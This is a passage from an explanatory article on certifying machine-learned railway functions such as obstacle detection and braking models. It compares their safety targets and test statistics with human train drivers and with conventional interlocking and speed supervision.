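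Röhrig also describes how the assessor's job changes. Assessors of conventional signalling software mostly check conformity with rules. For a learned component, the industry recognises no package of measures as sufficient for a given SIL, so the supplier has to show in each case that its measures work, and the verdict depends strongly on the assessor's expertise. Learned faults can be found only by testing. The project added a "section 2½" to the technical safety report for dangerous malfunctions that testers have found but engineers cannot remove without unwanted side effects.

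A known fault in the junction's program would normally have to be removed before the first train ran. Section 2½ states the difference openly, but it also shows how far the new process is from the old one. The list of 22 concerns is expert opinion, as was the link between SILs and techniques when the standards introduced it. But the signalling experts could draw on decades of working interlockings, whereas Röhrig knew of no obstacle detection system that fully takes over the driver's task.

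### The driver as a benchmark

EN 50126-2 assigns SILs only to functions of electronic equipment, so drivers never had one, but European law offers a way to use drivers as a benchmark. Under Regulation 402/2013, an applicant can justify a risk by following codes of practice, estimating the risk explicitly, or making a comparison with a similar system that has proved acceptably safe in use. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, argue that the driver can be that similar system, and that a camera is close enough to the human eye for the comparison. They work at a research centre attached to Germany's Federal Railway Authority, but the paper is not an official position.

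The comparison needs figures for drivers, which are scarce. Tagiew and Balaji describe 711 reactions by 43 qualified drivers in two simulators. Orange or brown cubes appeared about 800 metres ahead, and the drivers sounded the horn when they noticed one. The data contain reaction times, but the researchers have not published how many cubes the drivers missed, the figure most needed to set a target.

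According to accident records from an unnamed European region for 2022 to 2024, drivers could avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%) and about 12% in all conditions. Braking distance is probably the main reason they could not avoid more. In German field tests, drivers typically noticed a person at 240 metres by day and at less than 60 metres by night. Even if the driver reacts instantly, a train braking at the rate used above can stop within 240 metres only from 56 km/h or less, and within 60 metres only from 28 km/h or less.

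If drivers avoid 12% of collisions, a train with nobody watching would have about 14% more collisions. This suggests that any detector on a fast train would have a limited benefit, although early braking also makes some collisions less severe.

For safe.trAIn, Meller and colleagues set the target at one missed obstacle in a hundred. They derived this figure from a risk analysis with event trees, and it equals the driver error probability they take from a 1993 work by A. Hinzen. They assume that a regional train meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year, and they call the target SIL 2 on the IEC 61508 scale for equipment that acts only on demand. On the railway scale of failures per hour, the same performance would be around the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, so the SIL label is less informative than the 1% figure.

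About 300 independent encounters without a miss would support that figure at 95% confidence. In practice the test would have to be larger and allow a few misses, because even a detector with half the permitted miss rate would have only about a one in five chance of completing 300 encounters without a miss.

A network and human drivers can miss obstacles at the same average rate but in different ways. Drivers miss them for many reasons, such as tiredness or a glance at the controls, and one driver's lapse affects one train. If the 1% that a network misses consists of people crouching in dark clothing, every train in the fleet will miss every such person until someone retrains the network. Retraining corrects the mistake for the whole fleet, which no instruction to drivers can do. But someone has to notice the mistake first, and a driverless train may hit something without recording it. Impact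 sensors would help, and they would make it possible to count misses in service.

The driver is therefore a sensible benchmark for watching the track, with separate targets for distance, light and type of obstacle. This benchmark has little bearing on other tasks. Railways built interlockings because they did not want to depend on people noticing a conflicting train, so a detector that matches the driver cannot replace an interlocking.

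### Four functions compared

A learned braking model can be a network that reproduces the braking formula, or one that predicts from sensor data how well the train will brake on wet leaves. The second has no formula to reproduce, but engineers can still use it to make driving smoother if train protection enforces a cautious limit calculated in the conventional way. In the table, "alone" means no other system prevents the accident.

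| Function | Development process | Proof | Diversity or monitor | Statistics | SIL 4 alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route locking | Full EN 50716 process | Program against the signalling principles, data against the track plan | Second program or rule-based monitor | Cannot show the rate before service | Yes, established practice |
| Speed supervision | Full EN 50716 process | Program against the braking formula | Coded processor or second program | Cannot show the rate before service | Yes, established practice |
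| Learned braking model | Covers the training software, not what the network learned | Possible where a formula exists | Strong: train protection limits the speed | Measured braking distances support modest claims | Only with a proof against a formula, and against the advice of EN 50716 |
| Obstacle detection | safe.trAIn's method, with unmeasured effect | Only for small changes to single images | Monitor can check reported objects, not missed ones; a second detector helps by an unknown factor | About 1% missed per encounter is testable if the scenes match service | No |
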